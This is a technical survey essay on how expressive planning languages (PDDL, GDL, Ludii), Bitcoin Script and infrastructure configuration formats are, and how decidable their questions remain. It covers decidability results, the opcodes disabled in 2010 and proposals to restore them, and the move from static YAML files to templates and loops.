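PDDL was created for a planning competition, and later competitions led to extensions. The organisers of the 2002 contest wanted planners to handle time and resources, so *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) added numeric variables and actions with durations. An action could now require a robot's battery level to be at least 5 and then reduce it by 5. Fox and Long acknowledged that the new language exceeded what planners of the time could do. For the next competition, *PDDL2.2* (Edelkamp and Hoffmann, 2004) added facts that become true at a known time, such as a shop being open, and brought back derived predicates, which are facts that follow from other facts. Another extension, PDDL+, describes changes that continue without the planner's involvement, such as a sink filling and overflowing if someone leaves the tap on. Claßen, Hu and Lakemeyer complained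 that the definition of PDDL's meaning had become complex and hard to analyse.

Numbers alone are enough to make planning undecidable, as Malte Helmert proved in 2002. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2012), in *Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*, summarise the proof, which turns any counter machine into a planning problem. Take the four-line program that doubles a number by lowering A once and raising B twice until A is zero. Its first two lines become three actions:

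```lisp
(:action line1-zero
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-line1) (= (A) 0))
  :effect (and (not (at-line1)) (at-line4)))

(:action line1-lower
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-line1) (> (A) 0))
  :effect (and (not (at-line1)) (at-line2) (decrease (A) 1)))

(:action line2-raise
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (at-line2)
  :effect (and (not (at-line2)) (at-line3) (increase (B) 1)))
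```

Line 3 is similar and returns to line 1. The initial state has `at-line1` true, A at 3 and B at 0, and the goal is `at-line4`. Only one action is possible in each state, so the only plan is a record of the program's run. It has ten actions, three for each unit of A and a final test for zero. The same translation works for any two-counter program, and a plan exists exactly when the program halts.

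A planner that tries ever longer plans will eventually find a solution if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever. Continuous change causes the same difficulty. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that when a planner for hybrid systems fails, its users cannot tell whether the problem has no solution. Some restricted models of continuous change are decidable. One allows variables to change at different rates, provided that each variable is reset whenever its rate changes and that variables with different rates are never compared.

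### Restrictions that restore decidability

Limiting the arithmetic does little to limit what a planning problem can express. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, 2023) studies problems in which actions can only compare a variable with a constant or add a constant to it. It builds multiplication, division and remainders from sequences of these actions, and uses them to write the Collatz procedure as a planning problem. Given 7, the actions subtract 2 as often as possible and count the subtractions in a second variable, which leaves a remainder of 1 and a count of 3. Because the remainder is 1, the next action raises it to 3. Further actions add 6 for each unit of the count and then 1 more, which gives 22, or $3 \times 7 + 1$.

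John Conway proved in 1987 that, for some procedures of this type, no algorithm can decide which starting numbers ever reach 1. Planning is therefore undecidable even with this limited arithmetic, and the limits also made problems longer to write.

Other restrictions work better:

| Numeric variables allowed | Whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Two integers and one variable with finitely many values | undecidable |
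| Two integers and no other variables | decidable |
| Any number, with conditions on them only in the goal | PSPACE-complete |
| Any number, changing by unspecified amounts | decidable |
| Any number, never negative and with no test for zero during the plan | decidable, but extremely hard |
| Any number of integers, each with a minimum and maximum | PSPACE-complete |

The second row comes from Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*. If the two variables hold the counters of a two-counter machine, there is nowhere to store its current line number. The proof treats the two values as a point on a plane. The actions' preconditions divide the plane along straight lines into finitely many regions, and the same actions are available throughout each region. The points at which plans leave a region form evenly spaced rows, so an algorithm can follow whole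 rows instead of individual points.

When numeric conditions appear only in the goal, no action can depend on a counter's value, so the order of the actions does not affect whether the final numbers are right. A planner only has to work out how often to repeat each loop of actions, which it can do by solving linear equations. Helmert had shown that this case is decidable, and Lauer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PSPACE Planning With Expressivity Beyond STRIPS*, proved that it is no harder than planning without numbers, even though the counters have no maximum. A user can still require, for example, that the robot deliver equal numbers of red and blue crates, with no upper limit.

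Qualitative planning removes exact counting instead. An action raises or lowers a variable by an unknown positive amount, so the variable cannot reliably store a number. Bonet and Geffner showed in *Qualitative Numerical Planning* (2019) that these problems are as hard as planning with actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

A decidable planning problem can still be impractical to solve. Dekker and Behnke (2024) proved in *Barely Decidable Fragments of Planning* that, for variables that are never negative, the running time can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Exponential memory is enough if the goal cannot require exact values. The most familiar remedy is to give every variable a minimum and a maximum, which makes the number of states finite again. But Gigante and Scala (2023) caution in *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning* that bounded numeric planning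 is far harder in practice than basic planning, although both are PSPACE-complete.

### Calling code from inside an action

Even with numbers, some conditions are impractical to write in PDDL. Dornhege, Eyerich and colleagues (2009), in *Semantic Attachments for Domain-Independent Planning Systems*, give the example of loading a truck. Two cubes that each have half the volume of a cubic container do not fit inside it, because their sides are 79% as long as the container's. A numeric condition on volume would accept them. Dornhege and colleagues therefore let an action call a function in an outside library:

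```lisp
(:action load
  :parameters (?t - truck ?c - crate ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?p) (at ?c ?p)
                     ([canLoad ?t ?c]))
  :effect (and (in ?c ?t) (not (at ?c ?p))))
```

The square brackets mark the escape hatch. Here `canLoad` runs a packing algorithm and returns true or false. Other functions can compute effects, such as the position of a robot's arm after it puts something down.

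Since these functions can contain any code, the planner may never finish. Dornhege and colleagues showed that a planner keeps its usual guarantees if every function finishes, gives the same answer whenever the state is the same, and never chooses between possible outcomes. Even then, the guarantees hold only relative to what the functions compute. For example, the researchers' own packing algorithm was a quick approximation that could miss a valid arrangement, and the planner would then miss any plan that depended on it.

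The calls themselves added fairly little time. When Dornhege and colleagues replaced a simple fact with a function that only looked it up, most of the larger test problems took about a quarter longer. The computation inside a function can add much more. With real packing computations, a problem with four trucks and 18 packages took 244 seconds.

One technique is to write part of the condition in PDDL, where the planner can use it directly. In this example, the PDDL includes the volume limit as well as the call to the external function `canLoad`. The planner can then reject a crate that exceeds the remaining volume without running the function. When it estimates the distance to the goal, it can also use the volume limit without calling the function.

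Each function could return only one result, which was awkward for a robot that might grasp an object in many ways. *PDDLStream* (2018) allows procedures that generate possible values, such as grasps, one after another. Its algorithms solve an ordinary PDDL problem using a finite set of these values. If they find no plan, they can generate more values and try again. Each of these problems is decidable, but failing to find a plan with one set of values does not rule out finding one with more.

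### Replacing actions with a simulator

Francès, Ramírez and colleagues (2017), in *Purely Declarative Action Representations are Overrated*, went further and hid the actions' descriptions from the planner entirely. Their planner has access to the goals and the facts in each state, but it uses a simulator to compute which actions are possible and what state follows from each.

This rules out most of the methods that made planners fast. One of the most important is to ignore everything that actions make false. In this simplified problem, the warehouse robot can pick up every crate without filling its hands, and it remains at every place it has visited. Facts only accumulate, so a planner can quickly find a plan for the simplified problem and use its length to estimate the distance to the real goal. The simplified problem also helps to identify promising actions and landmarks, which are facts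 that every plan must make true at some point. The planner needs a list of each action's effects to construct the simplified problem, but running a procedure reveals only what the action does in one particular state.

Francès and colleagues instead guided the search by novelty. Their planner prefers states that contain a fact, or a pair of facts, that it has not seen before among states with the same number of goals and likely subgoals achieved. They tested it on 380 problems from the 2011 and 2014 planning competitions, with a limit of one hour each:

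| Planner | Uses action descriptions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| BFWS(f5), also guided by novelty | yes | 283 |
| Simulator planner | no | 282 |
| LAMA | yes | 264 |
| A version of FF | yes | 172 |

LAMA and FF had been the leading planners of the previous 15 years. Results varied widely between types of problem, which the totals don't show. In Barman, in which a robot mixes drinks, the simulator planner solved 9 of 20 problems and LAMA solved 19. In Tetris, the simulator planner solved all 20 and LAMA solved 10.

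This is strong evidence that a planner can find plans without reading the actions, but the test counted only plans found. If a user needs to know that no plan reaches some dangerous state, a planner with only a simulator may have to visit every reachable state. The simplified problem, in which facts never become false, can sometimes show this at once, because a state that can't be reached there can't be reached in the real problem either.

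Simulators also let planners work on problems that are difficult to write in PDDL. Francès and colleagues modelled Pac-Man with PDDL-like rules, plus procedures that move the ghosts. *Classical Planning with Simulators* applied similar methods to Atari video games, for which no compact PDDL description exists.

### Game descriptions and the recursion restriction

The Game Description Language (GDL), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2005, has a similar purpose to PDDL. It gives a program the rules of a game it has never seen, and the program has to play without human help. According to *Game Description Language*, its keywords include `legal` for the moves a player may make, `does` for the move a player makes, `next` for facts about the following position, and `terminal` for the end of the game. This rule places a player's mark in noughts and crosses:

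```lisp
(<= (next (cell ?x ?y ?player))
    (does ?player (mark ?x ?y)))
```

GDL resembles Datalog, a language of recursive rules, but it also allows nested terms such as `(s (s zero))` for the number 2. Recursion over nested terms could go on forever, so the designers prevented recursive rules from building ever larger terms within a single position. A program can therefore always work out the legal moves.

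Saffidine (2014), in *The Game Description Language Is Turing Complete*, showed that this restriction is not enough. A game can simulate a Turing machine, with one position for each configuration of the machine, and its only player can win exactly when the machine accepts its input. The following rule shows how terms can still grow:

```lisp
(<= (next (count (s ?n)))
    (true (count ?n)))
```

A GDL rule that increases a number by one every turn does not count as recursive, because `true` refers to the current position and `next` to the following one. As in recursive SQL, repetition is harmless until it can create new values. Saffidine proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a GDL description is well formed. He also proposed a stronger restriction on recursion that makes this question decidable and the language no longer Turing-complete.

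GDL originally covered only games without chance or hidden information. An extension added both, and Thielscher (2011) proved in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal* that the extended language could describe any game in the standard mathematical form used in game theory. This universality differs from Turing-completeness, because a finite game can in principle be written out as a table.

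The same distinction matters for Ludii, which was built to model the world's traditional strategy games after its developers found GDL impractical for the task. *Ludii* (2019) proves that its language can describe every finite game without chance or hidden information. The proof uses a board with one point for every position in the game's tree of possible moves, and the players move a single token from point to point. For noughts and crosses, this board would have 549,946 points. The theorem therefore guarantees that a description exists, but not that it is practical to use. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (2022) extends the result to finite games with chance and hidden information.

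Ludii's practical power comes from its connection to Java. *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (2019) explains that Ludii generates its language automatically from the classes in its source code. If the developers add a class for a new kind of move, game authors can use that move in their descriptions. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) concludes that Ludii can in theory support any rule that someone can program in Java. Game authors still write short descriptions from a fixed vocabulary, but Java code defines what each word means.

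### Language models as authors

Language models can now write these descriptions from plain English. *Text2World*, a 2025 benchmark, tested models on writing PDDL for hundreds of domains. Reasoning models did best, but even the strongest model had limited success.

Google DeepMind's *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) used Python instead. A language model read a game's rules and some recorded play, then wrote a program that listed the legal moves and computed the result of each. A conventional search algorithm used this program to choose moves. The method was tested on ten games, five with hidden information, and in nine it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. Neither project compared PDDL with Python on the same tasks.

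The Python programs are simulators, so a search algorithm can use them as readily as Francès and colleagues' planner used its hidden actions. Checking the code against recorded games can expose mistakes, but only in situations that came up in play. Someone would have to prove separately for each program that the game always ends, or that every player always has a legal move.

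## Bitcoin Script: operations disabled in 2010 and the efforts to restore them

Every coin in the digital currency Bitcoin has a short program attached that decides whether someone may spend it. Thousands of computers, called nodes, run these programs to check each transaction. Because any stranger may have written them, Bitcoin cannot rely on each author to prove that a program ends. Their language, Script, has conditionals but no loops. A node goes through the instructions once, in order, so every script ends.

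Script keeps its data on a stack. In a common type of script, the coin's owner specifies the hash of a public key, which is a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. To spend the coin, someone has to supply the key itself and a signature made with the matching private key:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|
| (start) | signature, key |
| `OP_DUP` | signature, key, key |
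| `OP_HASH160` | signature, key, hash of key |
| push the owner's hash | signature, key, hash of key, owner's hash |
| `OP_EQUALVERIFY` | signature, key |
| `OP_CHECKSIG` | true |

It is decidable whether anyone could ever spend a given coin, because transactions have a maximum size and so there are only finitely many to try. In practice, finding the answer may be as hard as forging a signature.

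### The operations disabled in 2010

Without loops, a script's length limits how many steps it runs but not how much work each step takes. Bitcoin Wiki's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* lists two bugs discovered on 28 July 2010. In one, `OP_LSHIFT`, which shifts the bits of a number, crashed some machines. The other let people spend coins they did not own. Nodes at the time joined the spender's input and the owner's script into a single program, so a spender could use `OP_RETURN` to end the program successfully before it reached the owner's conditions. A day later, developers found a block full of needless signature checks, which had made extra work for every node.

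In August, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, disabled fifteen operations in a change titled "misc changes". The blog post *wtf is op cat* lists them:

| Purpose | Disabled operations |
|---|---|
| Joining and cutting strings of bytes | `OP_CAT`, `OP_SUBSTR`, `OP_LEFT`, `OP_RIGHT` |
| Logic on individual bits | `OP_INVERT`, `OP_AND`, `OP_OR`, `OP_XOR` |
| Arithmetic | `OP_2MUL`, `OP_2DIV`, `OP_MUL`, `OP_DIV`, `OP_MOD` |
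| Shifting bits | `OP_LSHIFT`, `OP_RSHIFT` |

Only `OP_LSHIFT` had been involved in the July bugs. Bitcoin Wiki describes the rest of the change as a precaution against operations that nobody was using.

*OP_CAT in Tapscript* (Heilman and Sabouri, 2023) calls it folklore that `OP_CAT` was removed because it could exhaust a node's memory, since Bitcoin already rejected items of more than 5,000 bytes. Heilman (2023) had given that reason in *Proposed BIP for OP_CAT*, before the proposal was finished. `OP_DUP` copies the top item on the stack and `OP_CAT` joins the top two, so a script that alternates them doubles the item's length each round. Without a size limit, forty rounds (about 80 instructions) would turn one byte into $2^{40}$ bytes, or more than a terabyte. The 5,000-byte limit would have stopped the doubling after twelve rounds, and today's limit of 520 bytes would stop it after nine,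 at 512 bytes.

*The Great Script Restoration* recounts that two months before disabling the operations, Nakamoto wrote that Bitcoin's core design "was set in stone for the rest of its lifetime". For that reason, Nakamoto had tried to make Script support every type of transaction imaginable. The operations were easy to remove when one person could release a new version and expect everyone to install it, but restoring them now requires a much larger network to agree.

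### How a new operation can be added

Bitcoin's developers usually change the rules through a soft fork, which can only make them stricter. Upgraded nodes accept only transactions that the old rules also allowed, so nodes that have not upgraded can stay on the same network. A soft fork can still add an operation.

Tapscript, a version of Script that Bitcoin adopted in 2021, solves this problem with reserved instruction codes. A script that contains one of them succeeds immediately, so nobody would use it to protect coins. One of these codes, 126, was the original code for `OP_CAT`. Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP) 347, by Heilman and Sabouri, would make it `OP_CAT` again. Some scripts that now succeed would then fail, so the rules would become stricter even though script writers would gain an operation.

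### What OP_CAT would let a script do

`OP_CAT`, which joins two items, takes about a dozen lines of code, but it would let scripts work with data structures built from hashes. In a hash tree, each entry is the hash of the two entries below it, joined. To check that a key belongs to the tree, a script joins two hashes, hashes the result and repeats this up to the top. Thirty-two rounds are enough for a tree of about 4.3 billion keys. Script cannot do this now because it has no general way to join two items.

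The more controversial use depends on Schnorr signatures, which Tapscript also introduced. Such a signature contains a number

$$s = k + xe,$$

where $x$ is the private key, $k$ is a secret number for one-time use, and $e$ is a hash of three things: the public key, a public value derived from $k$, and a digest of the transaction. The mathematician Andrew Poelstra noticed in 2021 what happens if $x$ and $k$ are both 1. The public key and the value derived from $k$ are then the same known constant, $G$, and $s$ is one more than a hash that depends only on the transaction. Anyone can make this signature, so it does not show who is spending the coins, but it gives the script a reliable fingerprint of the transaction.

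The script first has to make sure that the $s$ supplied by the spender is genuine. *wtf is op cat* credits Dmitry Petukhov with a short way to do this:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|
| (start) | $s$ |
| push $G$ | $s$, $G$ |
| `OP_2DUP` | $s$, $G$, $s$, $G$ |
| `OP_SWAP` | $s$, $G$, $G$, $s$ |
| `OP_CAT` | $s$, $G$, signature |
| `OP_SWAP` | $s$, signature, $G$ |
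| `OP_CHECKSIG` | $s$, true |

The spender also supplies the parts of the transaction, such as the amounts and destinations. The script joins them with `OP_CAT`, hashes them in the same way and compares the result with $s$. If the two match, the parts are genuine, and the script can impose conditions on them. Script cannot add 1 to a number that large, but the spender can vary the transaction until the last byte of the hash has a convenient value, which takes 256 attempts on average.

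A covenant is a condition on where coins may go next. One use is a vault, which lets coins leave only through an address with a waiting period. If a thief steals the key and starts a withdrawal, the owner has time to send the coins to a backup key.

A covenant can also require the next script to contain the same covenant with updated numbers. Each script still runs once and ends, but a series of transactions can then carry out a computation of any length. The repetition comes from outside the language, as it does when a loop outside the database restarts the Cypher query. A tool that checks one script at a time could not determine the result of the whole series.

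Covenants may be possible even without `OP_CAT`. Heilman and Sabouri cite ColliderScript, a 2024 construction that uses hash collisions to compute on items larger than 32 bits, but finding the collisions takes an enormous amount of computation.

### BitVM: computing outside the network

Robin Linus's BitVM, introduced in 2023, moves long computations off the network without changing Script. In its later version, BitVM2, an operator runs a program privately, puts down a deposit, and commits to the result and a series of intermediate results. If the final result is wrong, at least one intermediate result does not follow from the one before. A challenger can point to that step, and the nodes run a script that checks only that step. If it is wrong, the operator loses the deposit.

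The nodes run none of the program unless someone objects. Users therefore depend on at least one honest challenger to watch the operator, whereas every node checks an ordinary script in full. According to Heilman and Sabouri, `OP_CAT` would let BitVM2 use smaller transactions and avoid a setup procedure that users have to trust.

### Restoring everything with a cost budget

Rusty Russell and Julian Moik want to bring back all fifteen operations. They first posted their plan in September 2025 and submitted two parts of it in March 2026. BIP 441, *Restoration of disabled script (Tapleaf 0xC2)*, would re-enable the operations in a new version of Tapscript with much higher limits:

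| Limit | Tapscript now | BIP 441 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest item | 520 bytes | 4,000,000 bytes |
| All items together | none | 8,000,000 bytes |
| Number of items | 1,000 | 32,768 |
| Numbers in arithmetic | 32 bits | any length that fits in an item |

Script had no loops before August 2010 either, so full restoration would not add any, but a single operation could then take a long time. *Varops Budget For Script Runtime Constraint* (BIP 440; Russell and Moik, 2026) therefore gives each transaction a budget of 10,000 units per unit of its weight, a measure of its size. A signature check uses 500,000 units. Hashing uses 50 units per byte, copying 3 and comparing 2. Nodes reject any transaction that exceeds its budget. The scheme resembles gas, Ethereum's charge for computation.

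In the doubling script, `OP_DUP` uses $3L$ units of the budget for an item of $L$ bytes and `OP_CAT` uses $6L$, so $n$ rounds starting from one byte use $9(2^n - 1)$. A transaction with a weight of 600 has a budget of 6 million units. The first 19 rounds use 4,718,583 units, and the 20th would bring the total to 9,437,175, so the script fails in the 20th round. In a larger transaction, the item size limit would stop the script after 21 rounds, when the item is about two megabytes.

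Multiplication takes more computation because the work grows with the product of the two lengths. A number could be 4,000,000 bytes long, but multiplying two numbers longer than about 109,000 bytes each would exceed the budget of a transaction that filled an entire block.

For most operations, the amount of the budget used depends on the length of the items, not on their values. Russell and Moik say a tool can therefore prove that many scripts stay within budget on every possible input. Russell explained that the fixed limits should be too high to matter for real scripts but low enough for developers to test the worst case of each operation.

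The budget is judged against the slowest block that Bitcoin already allows. A block can contain 80,000 signature checks, and Julian Moik timed these at one to two seconds on a modern processor in *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (GSR)* (2025). Russell and Moik then filled blocks with the most time-consuming use of each operation and ran them on 14 machines, including a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer. On every machine, the slowest new block took less time than the slowest block already possible. After earlier tests, they had increased how much of the budget hashing and copying use (*Submission of varops budget and tapscript leaf 0xc2 BIPS*, Russell and Moik, 2026).

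Russell O'Connor, who works on another Bitcoin scripting language called Simplicity, objected to the budget. He warned Moik that separate limits on signatures and other operations would make it hard for miners to choose which transactions to put in a block. Moik replied that the new budget replaces the signature limit. Because the budget is proportional to weight, any set of valid transactions that fits in a block is also within the block's total budget.

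A reviewer raised the other objection in *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (Great Script Restoration)*, arguing that matching today's worst case was not ambitious enough and suggesting a target of one or two seconds per block on some agreed minimum hardware. New features are the best opportunity to set stricter limits, because stricter limits on existing scripts could make some people's coins unspendable. Someone replied in the same discussion that the tests use items of up to two megabytes, and that operations on 10-kilobyte items run much faster.

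Restoring operations also exposes details that the restriction had hidden. In the review thread *BIP440* (2026), a reviewer could not see why the order in which a computer stores a number's bytes should matter to a script. Russell replied that it always had, but that this was hard to tell with so many operations disabled. Felleisen's test for expressive power predicts this effect, since a new feature can distinguish things that were previously interchangeable.

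### Arguments for one operation, for all of them and for none

Heilman and Sabouri present `OP_CAT` as a simple, modular tool in the spirit of Unix, whose small programs people can combine. They kept the 520-byte limit so that people could judge the operation separately from any increase in the limit. A narrow change is easier to review, but the covenant construction shows that a small operation can have large effects when combined with signatures.

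Russell and Moik object that each narrow proposal needs its own protection against slow scripts, usually a severe limit on what the new operation can do. A common budget would solve this once for all of them. They also argue that the 2010 restrictions took away much of users' control over how their coins can be spent, and with it the ideal of programmable money without a trusted third party.

Opponents of both plans value Bitcoin's rules partly because they rarely change. *wtf is op cat* attributes this view to Luke Dashjr, a former editor of the improvement proposals, who for months declined to give the `OP_CAT` proposal a number because it lacked broad support. Other critics expect larger scripts to raise fees, or fear that traders will profit by getting their transactions processed before other people's, as happens on Ethereum. Poelstra answers that Bitcoin reveals less about pending contracts,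 which reduces this advantage for traders but doesn't remove it. The blog post calls unintended consequences the hardest objection to answer, because a harmful covenant might be impossible to undo.

Supporters can point to some experience with `OP_CAT`. It has run on a Bitcoin test network since May 2024. In July 2024, a group of transactions on that network checked a cryptographic proof of a computation. Fractal Bitcoin, a separate currency, has supported the operation since it launched in September 2024. Neither has had a disaster, but an attacker has much less to gain on either than on Bitcoin itself.

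### Sixteen years of requests

Developers have repeatedly asked for the operations. When someone proposed restoring them in 2017, Peter Todd asked for examples of their use, and Heilman replied that he wanted `OP_CAT`, according to *A proposal to reintroduce the disabled script opcodes* (2017). Heilman and Sabouri's proposal got its number in April 2024 and has been marked "Complete" since March 2026, which means the specification is finished, not that the network has adopted it. Sabouri warns in his code submission, *CAT in Tapscript (BIP-347)* (2024), that even merging the code into Bitcoin's main software would not activate the operation. BIPs 440 and 441 are still drafts.

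The operations returned sooner on networks where fewer people had to agree to the change. Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017, re-enabled several of them in 2018, including `OP_CAT`, and planned to add loops in 2026. BSV, which later split from Bitcoin Cash, restored the disabled operations in 2025, according to BSV Blockchain's *historical opcodes and chronicle restoration*.

Bitcoin's need for near-universal agreement has kept the restriction in place even where its supposed reason no longer applies. The 520-byte limit makes the doubling script harmless, but `OP_CAT` is still disabled. In an ordinary programming language, a small group of maintainers can add a popular feature in the next release, and users who dislike it can ignore it. Bitcoin's nodes must all agree on whether each transaction is valid, so a disputed change can split the network.

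The same requirement makes it difficult to restrict Bitcoin further. BIP 110 was a plan to temporarily limit non-financial data in transactions, which its supporters regarded as spam, according to *BIP-110 Revival Push Brings Chain-Split And Replay Risks Back Into Focus* (Faridi, 2026). When its first mandatory rules took effect on 8 August 2026, nearly all miners produced blocks that broke them, as Dashjr acknowledges in *BLAKE2b Proof of Work (Consensus layer)*. The supporters' version of the chain stalled, and they later adopted a different mining algorithm, which separated them from the main network. Dashjr maintains that it was the miners who broke away.

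Bitcoin's next soft fork may leave the disabled operations as they are. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin BIP-54 Consensus Cleanup Soft Fork Plan* (2026) reports that the leading candidate is BIP 54, which fixes four old bugs. The developer Matt Corallo estimated an 80% chance that the network will prioritize BIP 54, but as of November 2026 it had no formal timetable.

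## Infrastructure configuration: from static files to templates, loops and programs

The obstacles to changing Bitcoin don't apply to configuration languages. A configuration file holds a program's settings, such as the address of its database. Most configuration formats begin as plain lists of names and values, and many have become programming languages.

An early case is `sendmail.cf`, the configuration file of a mail program that Eric Allman wrote at Berkeley in the early 1980s. Computer networks at the time had different forms of address, so Allman let administrators write rules for converting between them:

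```
R$-!$+    $2@$1
```

This rule turns `vax!ann` into `ann@vax`. The symbol `$-` matches one word, `$+` matches one or more, and `$1` and `$2` stand for the matched text. Sendmail reapplies a rule to its own output until the rule no longer matches, and one set of rules can call another. Without limits on memory and repetition, such rules could carry out any computation. They were also very hard to read. Since version 8, released in 1993, most administrators have written a short list of macros and used a text processor called m4 to generate `sendmail.cf` from it.

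### The complexity clock

Mike Hadlow's *The Configuration Complexity Clock* (2012) describes this kind of growth as a trip around a clock face. At 12 o'clock, a small business application hard-codes all its values. When the values start to change, the team moves them into a configuration file (2 o'clock), then into structured XML (4 or 5), and then into a rules engine with its own graphical interface (6). The engine cannot express some conditions, so the team spends months building a special language (9). In Hadlow's account, the team is then hard-coding everything again in a worse language, which has no good editor or debugger and needs as much testing as any other code when it changes.

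The clock is anecdotal. Hadlow admits he had never seen an organisation go all the way round, though he had seen plenty reach 5, 6 or 7 o'clock. He advises that beyond a certain complexity, it may be better to leave the values in the code and make releases faster. LMAX's *Minimise Configuration* adds that automated tests rarely cover more than one value of a setting, so changing it in production amounts to deploying untested code. In Rickard's *Heptagon of Configuration*, a later variant of the clock, teams go from templates to a special language, then to Bash scripts, and then to new tools with hard-coded behaviour.

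Two comments under Hadlow's post describe cases that do not fit the clock. Graham Poulter objected that Hadlow assumes a single copy of the program, whose settings change over time. If the program runs in many places with different settings, hard-coding them means maintaining a version of the code for each place. Jonathan Gilbert gave the example of `rc.conf`, the main configuration file of the FreeBSD operating system. It is a shell script, so it has had the full power of a programming language for decades, but most of its lines just assign a value to a name. One line in Gilbert's copy runs a small C program to calculate a setting. The format has stayed simple for most users because the few who need more can already write code in the file.

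### Features that enter through the back door

*Configuration Specifics*, a chapter by engineers who keep Google's systems running, explains why data formats gain programming features. The first problem is repetition, because one change requires edits to many files. The designers want to keep the format data-only, so programming features "creep through the back door". For example, someone adds a `count` attribute to a virtual machine's description. The count is an instruction to make several machines rather than a property of one, so the format now needs an interpreter. Text values can also gain features this way, as designers allow variables in them and later add checksums and list operations.

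Google's engineers concluded that such improvised languages are more complex than properly designed ones and usually less expressive, because nobody considered in advance how the features would interact. They also criticized several of Google's own systems for this.

### Twelve services written in five ways

Suppose a company runs twelve services that differ only in name and port. In YAML, a text format that uses indentation to show structure, the first two look like this:

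```yaml
services:
  billing:
    port: 8001
    settings:
      memory: 512
      replicas: 2
  search:
    port: 8002
    settings:
      memory: 512
      replicas: 2
```

To give every service a timeout, someone has to add `timeout: 30` in twelve places and may miss one. But a tool can read every value directly, so it can easily check that every service has a timeout and that no two share a port.

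YAML has its own way to avoid repetition. An anchor, marked `&`, names a block, and an alias, marked `*`, repeats it:

```yaml
services:
  billing:
    port: 8001
    settings: &shared
      memory: 512
      replicas: 2
  search:
    port: 8002
    settings: *shared
```

Changing the timeout now takes one edit. Used this way, anchors are only a convenience, because a tool can replace each alias with its block and then run the same checks. The replacement finishes unless a block contains an alias to itself, which YAML allows but a tool can detect. The result can still be enormous, because nine anchors that each list ten aliases to the one before can turn a single word into a billion copies.

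An alias can only repeat a block exactly. If the search service needs more memory, its author has to copy the whole block, and adding another shared field then takes two edits. Anchors also don't help with a field that depends on the service's name, such as a health-check address of `/billing/health`, so adding one still takes twelve edits.

A text template can fill in the name. This one uses the notation of Helm, a tool that packages applications for Kubernetes, which runs software on clusters of machines:

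```
services:
{{- range $name, $port := .Values.services }}
  {{ $name }}:
    port: {{ $port }}
    settings:
      memory: 512
      replicas: 2
{{- end }}
```

A separate file lists the names and ports. Adding the health-check address takes only one new line in the template. But the template is not valid YAML until Helm fills it in, and the template processor handles it only as text. If someone indents the new timeout two spaces too few, it becomes a property of the service instead of the service's settings, and the processor does not detect the mistake.

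Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud resources, has loops in its own language, HCL:

```hcl
resource "example_service" "all" {
  for_each = { billing = 8001, search = 8002 }
  name     = each.key
  port     = each.value
  memory   = 512
  replicas = 2
}
```

This loop produces structured data, so indentation does not matter. A tool can check the field names and types without running anything. Here it can also work out every value, because the list of services is in the file and HCL has no endless loops. If the list came from a variable, the tool could not tell whether two ports were the same.

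Finally, a Python program can build the same data and print it as JSON, a similar format:

```python
import json
ports = {"billing": 8001, "search": 8002}  # and ten more
services = {}
for name, port in ports.items():
    services[name] = {
        "port": port,
        "settings": {"memory": 512, "replicas": 2},
    }
print(json.dumps({"services": services}, indent=2))
```

| Form | Edits to add the same value everywhere | Edits to add a value based on the name | What a tool can check without running anything |
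|---|---|---|---|
| Static YAML | 12 | 12 | every value |
| YAML with anchors | 1 | 12 | every value, after replacing aliases |
| Text template | 1 | 1 | little beyond the template's own syntax |
| Terraform loop | 1 | 1 | field names and types, and every value if the list is in the file |
| Python program | 1 | 1 | syntax, and types if the author declares them |

For these two changes, moving from a template to Terraform or Python saves no edits. The result is easier to check in Terraform than in a template, and harder to check in Python. A general-purpose language is more useful when the services differ in complicated ways. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write infrastructure code, argues for such languages because teams can keep the infrastructure in the same codebase as the application and use the same editor and testing tools. Its claim that HCL lacks the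 power to handle loops and conditional logic is exaggerated, as the Terraform example shows.

### How the features arrived

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Terraform launches and soon has `count` |
| 2016 | Helm 2 builds its packages from text templates |
| 2018 | Pulumi launches, with infrastructure programs in general-purpose languages |
| 2019 | Terraform adds `dynamic` blocks (May) and `for_each` for resources (July) |
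| 2019 | Amazon Web Services (AWS) releases its Cloud Development Kit (CDK) for general use |
| 2020 | HashiCorp introduces CDK for Terraform |
| 2023 | AWS CloudFormation adds loops (26 July) |
| 2025 | GitHub Actions adds YAML anchors (18 September) |

Helm's templates have conditionals and loops, and a template can include itself, up to a limit of 1,000 levels. Google considers text templates excellent for web pages but hard for people and tools to maintain and analyse when they generate configuration.

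Terraform's `count` identifies copies by number. If someone removes the third of twelve names from a list, every later name moves up one place, and Terraform plans to change nine services and delete the twelfth when it should only delete the third. `for_each` solves this problem by identifying copies by name. `dynamic` blocks extend loops to the nested parts of a resource. HashiCorp kept one important restriction, that Terraform must be able to determine the number of copies before it creates anything, so that it can show the user a plan first. But HCL has an escape hatch, the `external` data source, which runs any program and reads its output.

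CloudFormation, the AWS service that creates resources from JSON or YAML templates, had no loops for its first twelve years. Devoteam's *Let’s look at CloudFormation loops* describes this as one of the service's main drawbacks, a view its writer had held for more than six of those years. AWS's *Accelerate your CloudFormation authoring experience with looping function* (2023) announced `Fn::ForEach`, which copies part of a template for each item in a list, and credited discussions with users for the feature.

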